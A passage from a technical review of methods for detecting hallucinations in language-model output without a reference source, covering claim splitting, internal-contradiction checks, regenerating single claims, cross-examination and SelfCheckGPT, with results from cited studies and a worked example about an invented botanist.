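The second answer about Marsh supports three of the eight claims (Scottish, botanist, director in 1960) and contradicts one (born in 1921). It doesn't mention the other four, which correspond to the label "neutral" in natural language inference and are easy to misread as disagreement. *VeriTrail* (2025), which checks generated text against source documents, instructs its human annotators to call a claim refuted only if they would be comfortable saying that, based on the documents, it is not true. By this test, the second answer doesn't refute the claim that Marsh wrote a book on mosses, because it doesn't mention one.

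The second answer addresses four of the biography's eight claims and contradicts one of those four, or 25%. If the checker counts omitted claims as disagreements, the figure rises to five of eight, or 63%. Some formulas also count claims that appear only in the second answer. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) divides the number of claims that two answers share by the number that appear in either. The second answer has six claims, three of them shared, so the answers share three of 11 claims and the disagreement score is 73%. The claims about Marsh's death in 1999 and her daughters raise the score because the biography doesn't mention either.

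Answers often leave out a claim because a model has to choose what to include. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGSC* that when several samples answer "Tell me about Einstein", one may focus on his academic work and another on his personal life. Leaving the neutral label out of the calculation doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a detector gives the moss book a 98% chance of being neutral, 1.5% of being supported and 0.5% of being contradicted. Dropping the 98% and rescaling the rest makes the book appear to have 75% support from an answer that never mentions it.

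When a sentence is neutral, Luo and colleagues compare its average chances of support and contradiction. If the two differ by more than 0.1, they split the sentence into atomic claims and score those. Otherwise, they skip it as irrelevant. This took about 60% less time than splitting everything, and it worked better than giving skipped sentences a fixed score of 0.5. However, they measured success by how well the score for a whole answer tracked its accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence about individual claims. Skipped sentences also get no verdict.

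Yet lowering a claim's score when other answers don't mention it can help to find errors. Bouchard and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a claim against other answers, for five models on two sets of questions. The score that counted only support, and so fell when other answers omitted the claim, ranked claims best in all ten cases. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.77 when they dropped the neutral label and 0.72 when they penalised only contradictions. This is plausibly because facts the model reliably produces tend to recur across answers, while invented details often appear once.

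This doesn't make the 63% a good estimate of anything, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks claims, and inflating every score leaves it unchanged. Someone deciding which claims to look up first can use omissions from other answers as a hint, but anyone reporting what share of a text is contradicted has to leave them out, because an omission doesn't prove that anyone made an error.

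### How often splitting goes wrong

Splitting is fairly reliable on the texts tested so far. Two members of Bouchard's team read 410 claims split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made sense only with the surrounding text, and the split had left out three claims. In *TriQua*, two language models judged that more than 99% of the facts extracted from biographies followed from the text. The *TriQua* splitter made more structural errors on a collection covering wider topics, probably because the sentences there were longer and more abstract.

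*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, also measured how splitting errors affect its scores. A manual review of 120 passages found problems in 11 (9%). Five had claims whose meaning had shifted slightly, three were incompletely split, two had unresolved references such as pronouns, and one produced a claim with no useful information. Correcting the splits changed the final scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when spread over all 120. Errors this small on average are little concern when comparing models, but someone deciding whether to delete a single sentence should first reread the original wording, in case splitting changed the meaning of the flagged claim.

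Bigger losses can occur when a checker combines its results for the individual claims to judge a whole sentence. *DecMetrics* (2025) accepted a statement only if the source supported every atomic claim in it, and fact-checking got slightly worse after splitting. The paper attributes this to the rule, because minor claims that are hard to verify can cause a true statement to be rejected. If a statement has eight true claims and the detector recognises each as supported 95% of the time, independently, the whole statement passes only 66% of the time. This evidence comes from checks against documents, but the arithmetic also applies to resampled answers.

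Too little splitting causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker tended to accept a multi-part claim when the evidence supported only part of it. Similarly, an answer that confirmed only Perth could lead a checker to accept the year 1921 as well. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a case in which splitting a scientific statement into three claims isolated the one that decided the verdict, which was about the direction in which certain neurons degenerate. This works under one rule the paper describes, in which a single refuted claim refutes the whole statement. Under another, a majority vote, two supported claims would outvote the refuted one.

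*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a text into smaller claims helped when each claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label. With coarse evidence or noisy labels, splitting made no difference or made verification worse. A whole resampled answer is coarse evidence, so a checker who only needs to flag individual claims does better not to recombine them into a verdict on the sentence.

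## Looking for contradictions inside one text

The cheapest reference-free check uses only the delivered text. It needs no access to the model, so it also works on a page of unknown origin. A person or a program can do it in four steps:

1. List the claims, wording each so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Group them by subject and attribute, for example all the claims about one person's birth and death.
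3. Compare every pair within a group and mark the pairs that cannot both be true.
4. Collect the dates, ages, quantities and rankings from the whole text and look for sets that cannot all be true, even if every pair can.

The checker then rereads the original wording of each conflict and looks for a reasonable reading on which all the claims are true.

### What grouping saves and what it misses

Comparing every claim with every other takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n claims. A text with 60 claims needs 1,770, which would take a person almost five hours at ten seconds each. If the claims are split into twelve groups of five and compared only within each group, the total falls to 120 comparisons, or 20 minutes. Grouping helps less when one group is large. If 30 of the 60 claims concern one person's career and the rest form six groups of five, the total is 495.

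Sixty claims form 34,220 groups of three. The fourth step replaces a search through all of these groups, because a checker who arranges the dates on a timeline can see most conflicts in one reading.

Grouping misses contradictions between claims in different groups. "She never left Scotland" might go under travel and "she spent 1952 at Kew Gardens in London" under career, so they would not be compared. It also fails if the checker files claims about "Marsh" and "the director" separately when they are the same person. Filing each claim under every relevant heading catches more of these contradictions but requires more comparisons.

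### A worked example

Suppose a model writes a longer biography of Helen Marsh, the invented botanist:

> Helen Marsh was born in Perth in 1921, the younger of two sisters. She studied in Glasgow and joined the botanic garden in Edinburgh in 1948. She became its director in 1960 and held the post for eleven years. Her book on mosses came out in 1957, with a revised edition in 1966, and won its Dundee-born author a medal. Her sister Ruth, born in 1924, drew the plates. Robert Hale succeeded Marsh as director in 1968. She died in 1999, aged 78.

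| Group | Claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and death | Marsh was born in Perth; was born in 1921; was born in Dundee; died in 1999; died aged 78 | 10 |
| Family | Marsh was the younger of two sisters; Ruth was her sister; Ruth was born in 1924 | 3 |
| Botanic garden | Marsh joined in 1948; became director in 1960; was director for eleven years; Hale succeeded her as director in 1968 | 6 |
| Book | Marsh wrote a book on mosses; it came out in 1957; a revised edition came out in 1966; it won a medal; Ruth drew the plates | 10 |
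| Education | Marsh studied in Glasgow | 0 |

Comparing the 18 claims only within groups takes 29 comparisons instead of 153. Only one pair conflicts, because it places Marsh's birth in both Perth and Dundee, which are separate cities. The years 1957 and 1966 do not conflict because they belong to different editions.

The timeline shows two more conflicts. Eleven years as director from 1960 would take Marsh to 1971, but Hale succeeded her in 1968. And if Marsh was born in 1921 and Ruth in 1924, Marsh was the elder sister, not the younger. A checker who did the arithmetic only within groups would miss this last conflict, because it involves both the birth group and the family group. The age at death is consistent, since someone born in 1921 was 77 or 78 in 1999.

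Only the conflict over the directorship could be explained without a false claim. Marsh could have returned to the post for three years after Hale, but nothing in the text suggests this. The three conflicts involve different claims, so the biography contains at least two false claims and very probably a third.

The conflicts involve nine of the 18 claims, and we can't tell from the text alone which of the nine are false. The other nine claims are not contradicted, but they could still be false.

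### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If a contradiction is still there on rereading, the delivered text contains an error. Finding none is only weak evidence that the text is correct, because many claims, like the one about Marsh's medal, appear only once, and nothing else in the text could conflict with them.

Two claims in a text may agree only because later text tends to fit an early mistake. Suppose Marsh was born in 1923 and died in 1999, aged 75 or 76. Once the model has written that she was born in 1921, it becomes more likely to write that she died aged 78. The matching age is therefore not independent evidence that the birth year is right.

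No published study seems to report what share of false claims are contradicted elsewhere in the same text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on factual errors and on internal contradictions, but took the two from different collections of text, so its data cannot show how often they occur together. Measuring this would mean labelling every claim in one set of texts both for truth and for conflict with the rest of its text. Without that figure, nobody can use the absence of contradictions to estimate how many claims are false.

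### How many contradictions detectors find

Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) built the usual test material, *CONTRADOC*, from news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts of up to about 2,200 tokens. They had GPT-4 write statements that contradicted a document, then either inserted one (178 documents) or replaced the original statement with it (271 documents). Human annotators confirmed the contradictions. Another 442 documents had none. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested and could outperform people, but *CONTRADOC* still describes it as unreliable.

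In 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the same documents (*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*). Liu, Xue and colleagues ran the newer GPT-6 Sol and several cheaper models that return only a verdict and its probability.

| Detector | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% |
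| GPT-4o, asked to review its answer | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 55% | 5% |

GPT-6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-4o with a review step, but Liu, Xue and colleagues used a single prompt that asked for a verdict without an explanation. The model may do better if it lists and compares the claims first.

GPT-6 Sol caught 93% of contradictions inserted alongside the original statement but only 53% of those that replaced it. A replacement removes the original, so the new statement conflicts only with what the rest of the document implies. Biographies that mention most facts once are closer to this case. GPT-6 Sol also caught more of the contradictions involving a negation or a number (90%) than of those about other facts (71%) or about someone's opinion or mood (40%).

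If one document in ten contained a contradiction, only 37% of GPT-6 Sol's flags would be correct at the rates above. The model's stated confidence does little to separate the correct flags from the false ones. Across the five kinds of error that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested, 69% of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes came with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

A checker also needs to locate the contradiction. With a single prompt, GPT-4o identified the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents. Tan and colleagues then deleted the sentences it identified and prompted it again, repeating this until it found no more. This raised the share to 63%, but the model listed more than six sentences per flagged document. A final prompt to keep only the truly inconsistent sentences cut the list to between two and three sentences, but lowered the share to 57%.

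Contradictions that occur naturally are probably harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that every system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had written into the papers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), several combinations of model and prompt found a total of 18 real contradictions in privacy policies, but 15 of them were each found by only one combination. A single run of one detector is therefore likely to miss many contradictions. Combining different kinds of detector may help. On planted contradictions in legal documents, *LegalWiz* (2025) got its best balance of precision and recall by pairing a natural language inference program with a language model.

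### How often long texts contradict themselves

Recent models rarely contradict themselves in ways that an automated checker detects. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. Their checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works much like the procedure above. It extracts passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every 11 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52 and the weakest model averaged 3.7. The most common errors were in the timeline and in facts and details, such as a change in someone's appearance.

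These rates are rough, because the checker also counts shifts of style and anachronisms, which are not always contradictions, and it presumably misses some real ones. If GPT-5 contradicted itself as rarely in factual writing, which the study did not test, a checker would find an error in about one of every 180 pages of 500 words, which would reveal very little about how many false claims the pages contained.

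The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to the story's length, so a longer text gives a checker more to find. But *ConWriter* (2026) reports that, on a small set of prompts, some models made fewer errors per word in longer stories than in shorter ones.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Reasoning models write out a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the user can see the trace, they can compare it with the answer. If the trace concludes that a museum opened in 1934 and the answer gives 1943, at least one year is wrong, though the answer may be correct. A trace may also contain "Perhaps 1931? No, 1934", which is not a contradiction because the second year replaces the first. A checker should therefore compare the answer with the trace's final conclusion.

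Detectors also struggle to find contradictions within reasoning. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol on 755 step-by-step solutions that annotators had marked for contradictions or incoherent reasoning, and it missed 63% of the marked ones. It did well on maths word problems but was close to chance on the other three kinds of problem.

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method for reasoning models. In one example, a small DeepSeek model was asked which city is home to the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. It answered New York three times out of four, but its reasoning traces named different companies, including Smith Barney and one connected with the advertising agency Ogilvy. New York was wrong, and comparing only the answers would have made it look fairly safe.

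RACE takes the model's main response and five resampled ones. A small language model, trained for the purpose, first reduces each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores with equal weight, and a higher total means that the main answer is more likely to be false:

- **Reasoning consistency** is the average probability that a step in the main reasoning contradicts the reasoning in the other responses. Steps that matter more to the answer count for more.
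- **Answer uncertainty** measures how widely the sampled answers are spread over different meanings.
- **Reasoning–answer alignment** measures how uncertain a language model is about the sampled answers when it has the main reasoning as context.
- **Internal coherence** is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that do not appear in the shortened version. A high share suggests that the model speculated a lot on the way.

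In symbols, the reasoning consistency score is

$$S_{CC} = \sum_j w_j \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta\big(C^{(j)}_{\text{main}}, C_i\big) \right)$$

where $C^{(j)}_{\text{main}}$ is step j of the main reasoning, $w_j$ is its weight, $C_i$ is the reasoning of sample i, N is the number of samples and δ is the probability of contradiction, which a natural language inference program estimates.

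Wang, Su and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. RACE had a higher AUROC than SINdex, the method it uses for answer uncertainty, in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, averaging 0.80 against 0.76. On HotpotQA, one of the sets, they also tested RACE with each score removed in turn and with each score alone. The table shows their results averaged over five models.

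| Score | AUROC alone | AUROC of RACE without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning–answer alignment | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Internal coherence | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The full RACE method reached 0.79. Reasoning consistency contributes most, and removing either of the last two scores lowers the result by less than half a percentage point. Internal coherence is the only score that uses a single response, and on its own it is barely better than guessing. RACE's gain therefore comes mainly from comparing responses with each other, and none of its four scores directly tests whether a trace contradicts the answer that follows it.

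Shortening the traces was important. Comparing full traces gave an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, and in the paper's 2025 preprint, adding this comparison to SINdex usually made SINdex worse. Full traces contain many abandoned ideas, which can be counted as contradictions even though the model never settled on them. In a timing test, RACE took 49% longer than producing the main response alone, mostly because it had to produce five more responses.

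## Regenerating a single claim and comparing the two versions

A checker with access to the model that wrote a text can make the model state a claim again, even if the text gives it only once. In a method that Mündler and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes a second version of a claim in each sentence, and a detector decides whether the two versions contradict each other.

### Filling a gap

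The method uses only prompts, so it also works on commercial models whose internals users cannot see. For the description of Freeman it runs as follows:

1. The model answers the request "Please tell me about William T. Freeman" with a description.
2. A small extraction program takes a triple from one sentence, here "He", "was born" and the date.
3. The checker removes the last element and prompts the model again with Freeman's name, the sentences before this one and the incomplete triple. The prompt asks for a next sentence that fills the gap and contains little else. ChatGPT wrote, "He was born in 1960."
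4. The detector, which can be the same model, receives the name, the earlier sentences and both versions, and explains whether the versions contradict each other.
5. A final prompt asks the detector to conclude with yes or no.

If a sentence yields several triples, steps 3 to 5 run once for each.

The explanation in step 4 helps the detector. ChatGPT recognised 83% of the contradictions when it explained first but only 65% when it answered yes or no immediately, and precision was nearly the same. Taking a majority vote over five explanations cost more and recognised only 78%.

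The earlier sentences in the prompt keep both versions on the same subject, but they also carry mistakes forward. If a description has already given the wrong birth year for Freeman, both versions of a later sentence about his age will probably fit that year, and the detector will find no conflict.

### Two versions of one sentence

Mündler and colleagues define self-contradiction as two inconsistent sentences that a model generates "within the same context". The context is all the text before a given position, plus the incomplete triple. The two sentences are alternatives for that position, and the user receives only the first. The study reports contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, meaning that these sentences conflicted with their alternatives, not with other sentences in the same description. The paper leaves comparisons between sentences within a description to future work.

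The contradictions do not depend on random word choice either. In the main experiments, ChatGPT wrote the descriptions at temperature 1 and the second versions at temperature 0. When it wrote both at temperature 0, the detector still flagged 17.4% of sentences, down from 18.3%. The changed prompt must therefore cause most of the disagreement. A model can give one year when continuing a biography and another when filling in a missing date, even if it always picks the most probable word.

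### How much the prompt should fix

The prompt for the second version has to keep the subject the same while leaving the answer open. Mündler and colleagues compared their gap-filling prompt with three others.

| Prompt for the second version | Sentences with a contradiction | Detector precision |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the description | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Rephrase the sentence | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Write questions about the sentence, then answer them | 10.3% | 81.9% |
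| Fill the gap in the triple | 17.7% | 84.2% |

For example, a description of Helen Marsh, a fictional botanist, might include the sentence "She was born in Perth in 1921." A model asked only to continue the description may write that she studied in Glasgow, which cannot contradict the claim about her birth. A model asked to rephrase the sentence has the year in its prompt and repeats it. If the model writes questions about the sentence, the results vary with how narrow it makes them. A fill-in-the-gap prompt specifies the person and the event but leaves out the year.

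As with open questions, some gaps have more than one correct answer. Given "Marsh" and "wrote", a model could correctly name her book on mosses the first time and a paper on ferns the second.

### What the study found

The test covered 30 subjects from Wikipedia, ranging from Homer Simpson to an Indonesian football stadium. Four models from 2023 each described every subject three times, producing 360 descriptions that averaged about 7 to 13 sentences. Human annotators labelled the sentence pairs. The researchers left out subjects that the models refused to describe or gave irrelevant answers about, so the results do not cover the topics the models knew least about.

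| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions not verifiable online | ChatGPT's precision as detector | ChatGPT's recall as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% |

The stronger models contradicted themselves in a smaller share of sentences, but GPT-4 wrote longer descriptions than Vicuna. Multiplying the rates by the average lengths gives about 2.0 contradictory sentences per GPT-4 description and 1.7 per Vicuna description. On another 100 unlabelled subjects, ChatGPT flagged 12.7% of its own sentences as contradictory, and a larger share when the subject was obscure.

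The annotators searched Wikipedia, including articles in other languages, and then the wider web to see whether a contradiction could be settled. For 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, they found no text that confirmed or refuted the claims. The researchers therefore argue that their method complements checks that rely on search. In one unverifiable pair generated by Llama 2, the first version says Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg was known for his conservative views and the second says he was known for his liberal policies. A person could be known for both, so some of these pairs may not be strict contradictions.

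The unverifiable pairs also affect the finding that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The annotators marked a sentence as false if they found nothing online to support it, so an unverifiable pair would count as two false sentences even though one might be true. If the 63.1% includes every unverifiable pair, the annotators refuted both sentences in only about 28% of the contradictions.

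This changes how likely the delivered sentence is to be false when the two versions contradict each other. Assuming the delivered sentence is the false one in half of the pairs with only one false sentence, it is false in about 82% of all contradictions if the 63.1% figure is right, and in about 64% if the lower figure is.

### What the recall figure covers

The 83.2% recall is the share of contradictory pairs that the detector recognised, not the share of ChatGPT's false claims that the method found. If the model makes the same false claim again when it fills the gap, the two versions agree and the recall figure does not count the error. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can generate the same falsehood consistently, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that many factual hallucinations produce no contradiction.

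The detector flagged 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers to 1,500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. Of those flags, 83.2% were correct, so about 15% of the answers were in real contradictions. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, found that ChatGPT answered 54% of another PopQA sample incorrectly. Even if every real contradiction involved a wrong answer, the flags would have identified only about 28% of the wrong answers. This figure is approximate because the two studies prompted the model differently.

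Giving the models documents found by search lowered the share of flagged answers to 12.7% for ChatGPT, and from 38.0% to 21.5% for Llama 2. The remaining contradictions often arose because the documents were irrelevant or lacked the answer.

### The detector, the cost and the repair

As detectors on ChatGPT's descriptions, Vicuna found only 25.1% of the contradictions and Llama 2 found 45.8%. When they did flag a pair, both were right at least 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many contradictions they missed. Vicuna tended to produce made-up reasons why two claims could both be true. For a musician born in Nebraska in one version and California in the other, its output included the reasons that both are US states, that she might have moved, and that she might have misremembered her birthplace in an interview.

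GPT-4 detected contradictions in ChatGPT's text better than ChatGPT did, with 91.3% precision and 82.1% recall. Its recall fell to 65.7% on its own text, where the differences between paired sentences were often subtler. This suggests that stronger models' contradictions may be harder to detect as well as rarer.

ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens, and checking one took 79 times as many. That cost about four US cents in 2023. Each prompt repeats all the earlier sentences, so a description twice as long costs nearly four times as much to check.

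The repair step removes conflicting information from flagged sentences over three rounds, then deletes any sentence that the detector still flags. This removed 89.5% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's descriptions and kept the number of sentences without a contradiction about the same. Deleting every flagged sentence at the start removed slightly more contradictions but also reduced the number of sentences without one by about 11%. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the repair can remove correct information. For example, ChatGPT placed Skopje first in central North Macedonia and then, correctly, in the north, and the repaired sentence gives neither location.

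In an appendix, Mündler and colleagues compared their prompted detector with SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues' method of comparing a passage with many further samples. ChatGPT wrote the text and did the checking. The first test was to find contradictions in sentence pairs. The second was to find false sentences, and both methods used 20 alternative versions to do so. The prompted detector did substantially better in both tests, most clearly on the sentence pairs, the task it was designed for. The comparison covered the SelfCheckGPT variants based on word frequencies, similarity of wording and multiple-choice questions. It left out the variant that prompts a language model to compare the texts, which did better than the multiple-choice one in later tests.

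### Questioning the model about its claim

A model can also answer questions about a claim it has made. Cohen and colleagues modelled their method on the cross-examination of a witness. One model, the examiner, receives a claim made by another, the examinee, and writes questions about it. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds. It then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can take both roles with different prompts.

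In one example, the examinee has claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim. Examiners asked six or seven questions per claim on average. Some questions reworded the claim, while others tested something the claim implies. To check that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, the examiner asked for the children's ages and birth order.

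The table gives the results with GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee. The researchers ran each examination three times and rejected a claim if the examiner rejected it in at least two runs.

| Question set | GPT-3 claims that were wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20.2% | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| Natural Questions | 49.9% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| PopQA | 56.1% | 82.2% | 71.4% |

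Recall here covers all the wrong claims, not just those that led to a contradiction. The LAMA result is the most impressive, since only a fifth of all the claims were wrong, compared with four-fifths of the rejected ones. ChatGPT examining itself did better on PopQA, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 85.4. Simpler checks, such as asking the model whether it was sure, reached at most 65.2. A fairer baseline is about 70, the F1 from rejecting every claim, since more than half of ChatGPT's claims were wrong.

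The examiner is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may reject a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, even when the examinee has not contradicted itself. It also rejected the 9% to 15% of claims on which it reached no clear verdict. These rejections help to explain why cross-examination found a larger share of errors than the PopQA comparison suggests for gap-filling, though asking several questions also gives the examinee more chances to contradict itself.

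When an examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80% of cases. For example, GPT-3 or ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same number when questioned. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned a set of false facts that are consistent with each other. Wrong answers can also lead an examiner to reject a true claim, and they appeared in 45% of such rejections.

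*Cross-Examiner* (2025) narrows the examiner's role. It extracts triples from a model's explanation of an answer and turns them into yes-or-no questions, each paired with the reply that would agree with the explanation. A separate step compares the model's replies with the expected ones, so the outcome depends less on what the examiner knows. Because the method tests only whether the explanation agrees with later answers, a model that is consistently wrong could still pass.

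### Generating support for a claim

In *AutoHall*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2023) looked for contradictions between passages of invented evidence. They took claims on climate, health and other topics from datasets in which people had labelled each claim true or false. For each claim, a model wrote a "reference", a paragraph summarising a supposed source, and then judged the claim by that paragraph. If the judgement disagreed with the human label, the researchers counted the reference as a hallucination. By this measure, 18% to 28% of the references by ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models were hallucinated. This measure is indirect, because a reference full of false details can still lead to the right judgement.

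To detect the hallucinated references without using the labels, the model wrote 13 more references for the same claim and compared each with the original. One contradiction was enough to flag the original. Half the references in the test sets were hallucinated, so flagging every reference would have been correct 50% of the time. ChatGPT classified 63% to 65% correctly for climate claims and Wikipedia claims, and the Llama 2 models classified between 52% and 67% correctly.

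Flagging a reference after a single contradiction becomes less reliable as the number of comparisons grows. If a detector wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of pairs, independently, it will flag about 49% of consistent references after 13 comparisons. Cao and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall as they compared against more references. They kept all 13 because F1 continued to rise, but on a balanced test set F1 is biased towards flagging too much, since flagging everything already gives an F1 of 67.

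The number of contradictions is more informative than whether there is one. When ChatGPT checked Wikipedia claims at a low temperature, hallucinated references contradicted 2.2 of the 13 others on average, and factual ones contradicted 0.9. Six or more contradictions occurred almost only with hallucinated references. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) still uses the simpler rule, labeling a whole answer non-factual if any of its sentences contradicts one of several sampled answers. It also computes a weighted score, which makes a single mistaken flag less decisive.

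### Regenerating key facts

Gupta and colleagues check a text by asking a question about each name or number in it and comparing the new answer with the original. Unlike the gap-filling prompt, the question omits the preceding text, so it does not repeat earlier mistakes. But it can also omit necessary context. For example, their system produced the question "Who was the building named after?" without specifying the building.

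Their method adds a second check for answers that match. If a statistical test cannot distinguish the probabilities of the five most likely tokens from equal probabilities when the model regenerates the fact, the method assumes the model is guessing and marks the fact as hallucinated despite the match. This check raised the score on WebQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.56 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the gain was no more than 0.03 on any set for Qwen2.5 7B.

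Those scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging changes. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of errors in the data. The table compares the method with the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model to check the text against 20 samples.

| Collection | Key facts, Llama 3.1 | SelfCheckGPT, Llama 3.1 | Key facts, Qwen2.5 | SelfCheckGPT, Qwen2.5 |
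|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WebQA | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3 biographies | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Regenerating key facts was ahead in three of the eight comparisons, behind in four and level in one. Its advantage is that it needed an average of 3.8 model calls per answer instead of 20. On Natural Questions it took about 9.5 seconds with Llama 3.1, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT. Regenerating key facts also beat *SAC3* (2023), which rewords the user's question and compares the answers, on all three question sets with both models.

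Guessing alone would score about 0.73 on the biographies. GPT-3 wrote them and newer models checked them, so this is a comparison between models, not a test of whether GPT-3 contradicts itself.

The method's questions about randomly chosen words scored within about 0.02 of its questions about names and numbers on all three question sets. The benefit seems to come more from making the model answer again than from choosing the right facts to ask about.

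Some apparent false alarms in these tests were correct. One question asked which office building for White House staff used to be the State, War, and Navy Building. The model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, although it was built between 1871 and 1888. The method flagged the answer for the wrong year, which would help someone checking the text, but the flag counted as a false alarm because the answer named the right building.

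The test for guessing needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Gupta and colleagues suggest running the check on an open model instead, but a contradiction then shows only that two models disagree.

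## Measuring disagreement across many sampled answers

Checking a text against only one further answer often misses an error. Suppose a model gives a scientist's year of birth as 1955 90% of the time and as 1960 the other 10%, and the text being checked wrongly says 1955. One further answer has a 10% chance of conflicting with the text. With ten further answers, the chance that at least one conflicts rises to 65%. Researchers have also built several scores from counts of how many answers conflict.

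### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, sends the same prompt to the model several more times and compares each sentence of the delivered text with every sample. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- **Similar wording.** A program called BERTScore finds the sentence in each sample that is closest in meaning, word by word. The less similar these sentences are on average, the more suspect the original.
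- **Multiple-choice questions.** One program writes questions about the sentence. Another answers them from the delivered text and again from each sample, and the score rises with the share of answers that differ.
- **Word counts.** A program counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the delivered text together. The sentence's rarest word sets its score.
- **Natural language inference.** A small trained program estimates how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence, leaving out the neutral label, and averages the results.
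- **Prompting.** A language model reads one sample at a time and answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average.

If 14 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.7 on the last measure. A sample can fail to support a sentence by contradicting it or by never mentioning its subject, so a high score does not prove that the model contradicted itself.

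For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages at temperature 0 and 20 samples of each at temperature 1. The subjects came from the longest fifth of the articles in a Wikipedia collection, which kept out very obscure ones. Annotators judged 27% of the sentences accurate, 33% partly false and 40% wholly false. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding every sentence containing anything false, and for finding the wholly false sentences after removing the 32 passages that GPT-3 had made up entirely. The last column gives the correlation between the average score of a passage and the human labels, where 1 is perfect.

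| Method | Any false sentence | Wholly false sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Similar wording | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Natural language inference | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

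The 0.93 in the first column is less impressive than it looks because guessing already scores 0.73. The second task is closer to checking a mostly accurate text, and the best variant scored only 0.53 on it. When the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score for prompting rose to 0.65 on the second task and hardly changed on the first.

Word counts did surprisingly well for a method that needs no detector. If the delivered text gives 1921 as a year of birth and none of the 20 samples contains that number, the sentence stands out, but so does a sentence with an unusual adjective. Prompting takes the most computation, since checking eight sentences against 20 samples needs 160 prompts. Manakul and colleagues suggest natural language inference as the practical compromise.

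GPT-3 is long out of use. On newer models' answers, the prompting variant scored lower on all three question sets that Gupta and colleagues tested, though the score also depends on how common errors are.

### Semantic entropy

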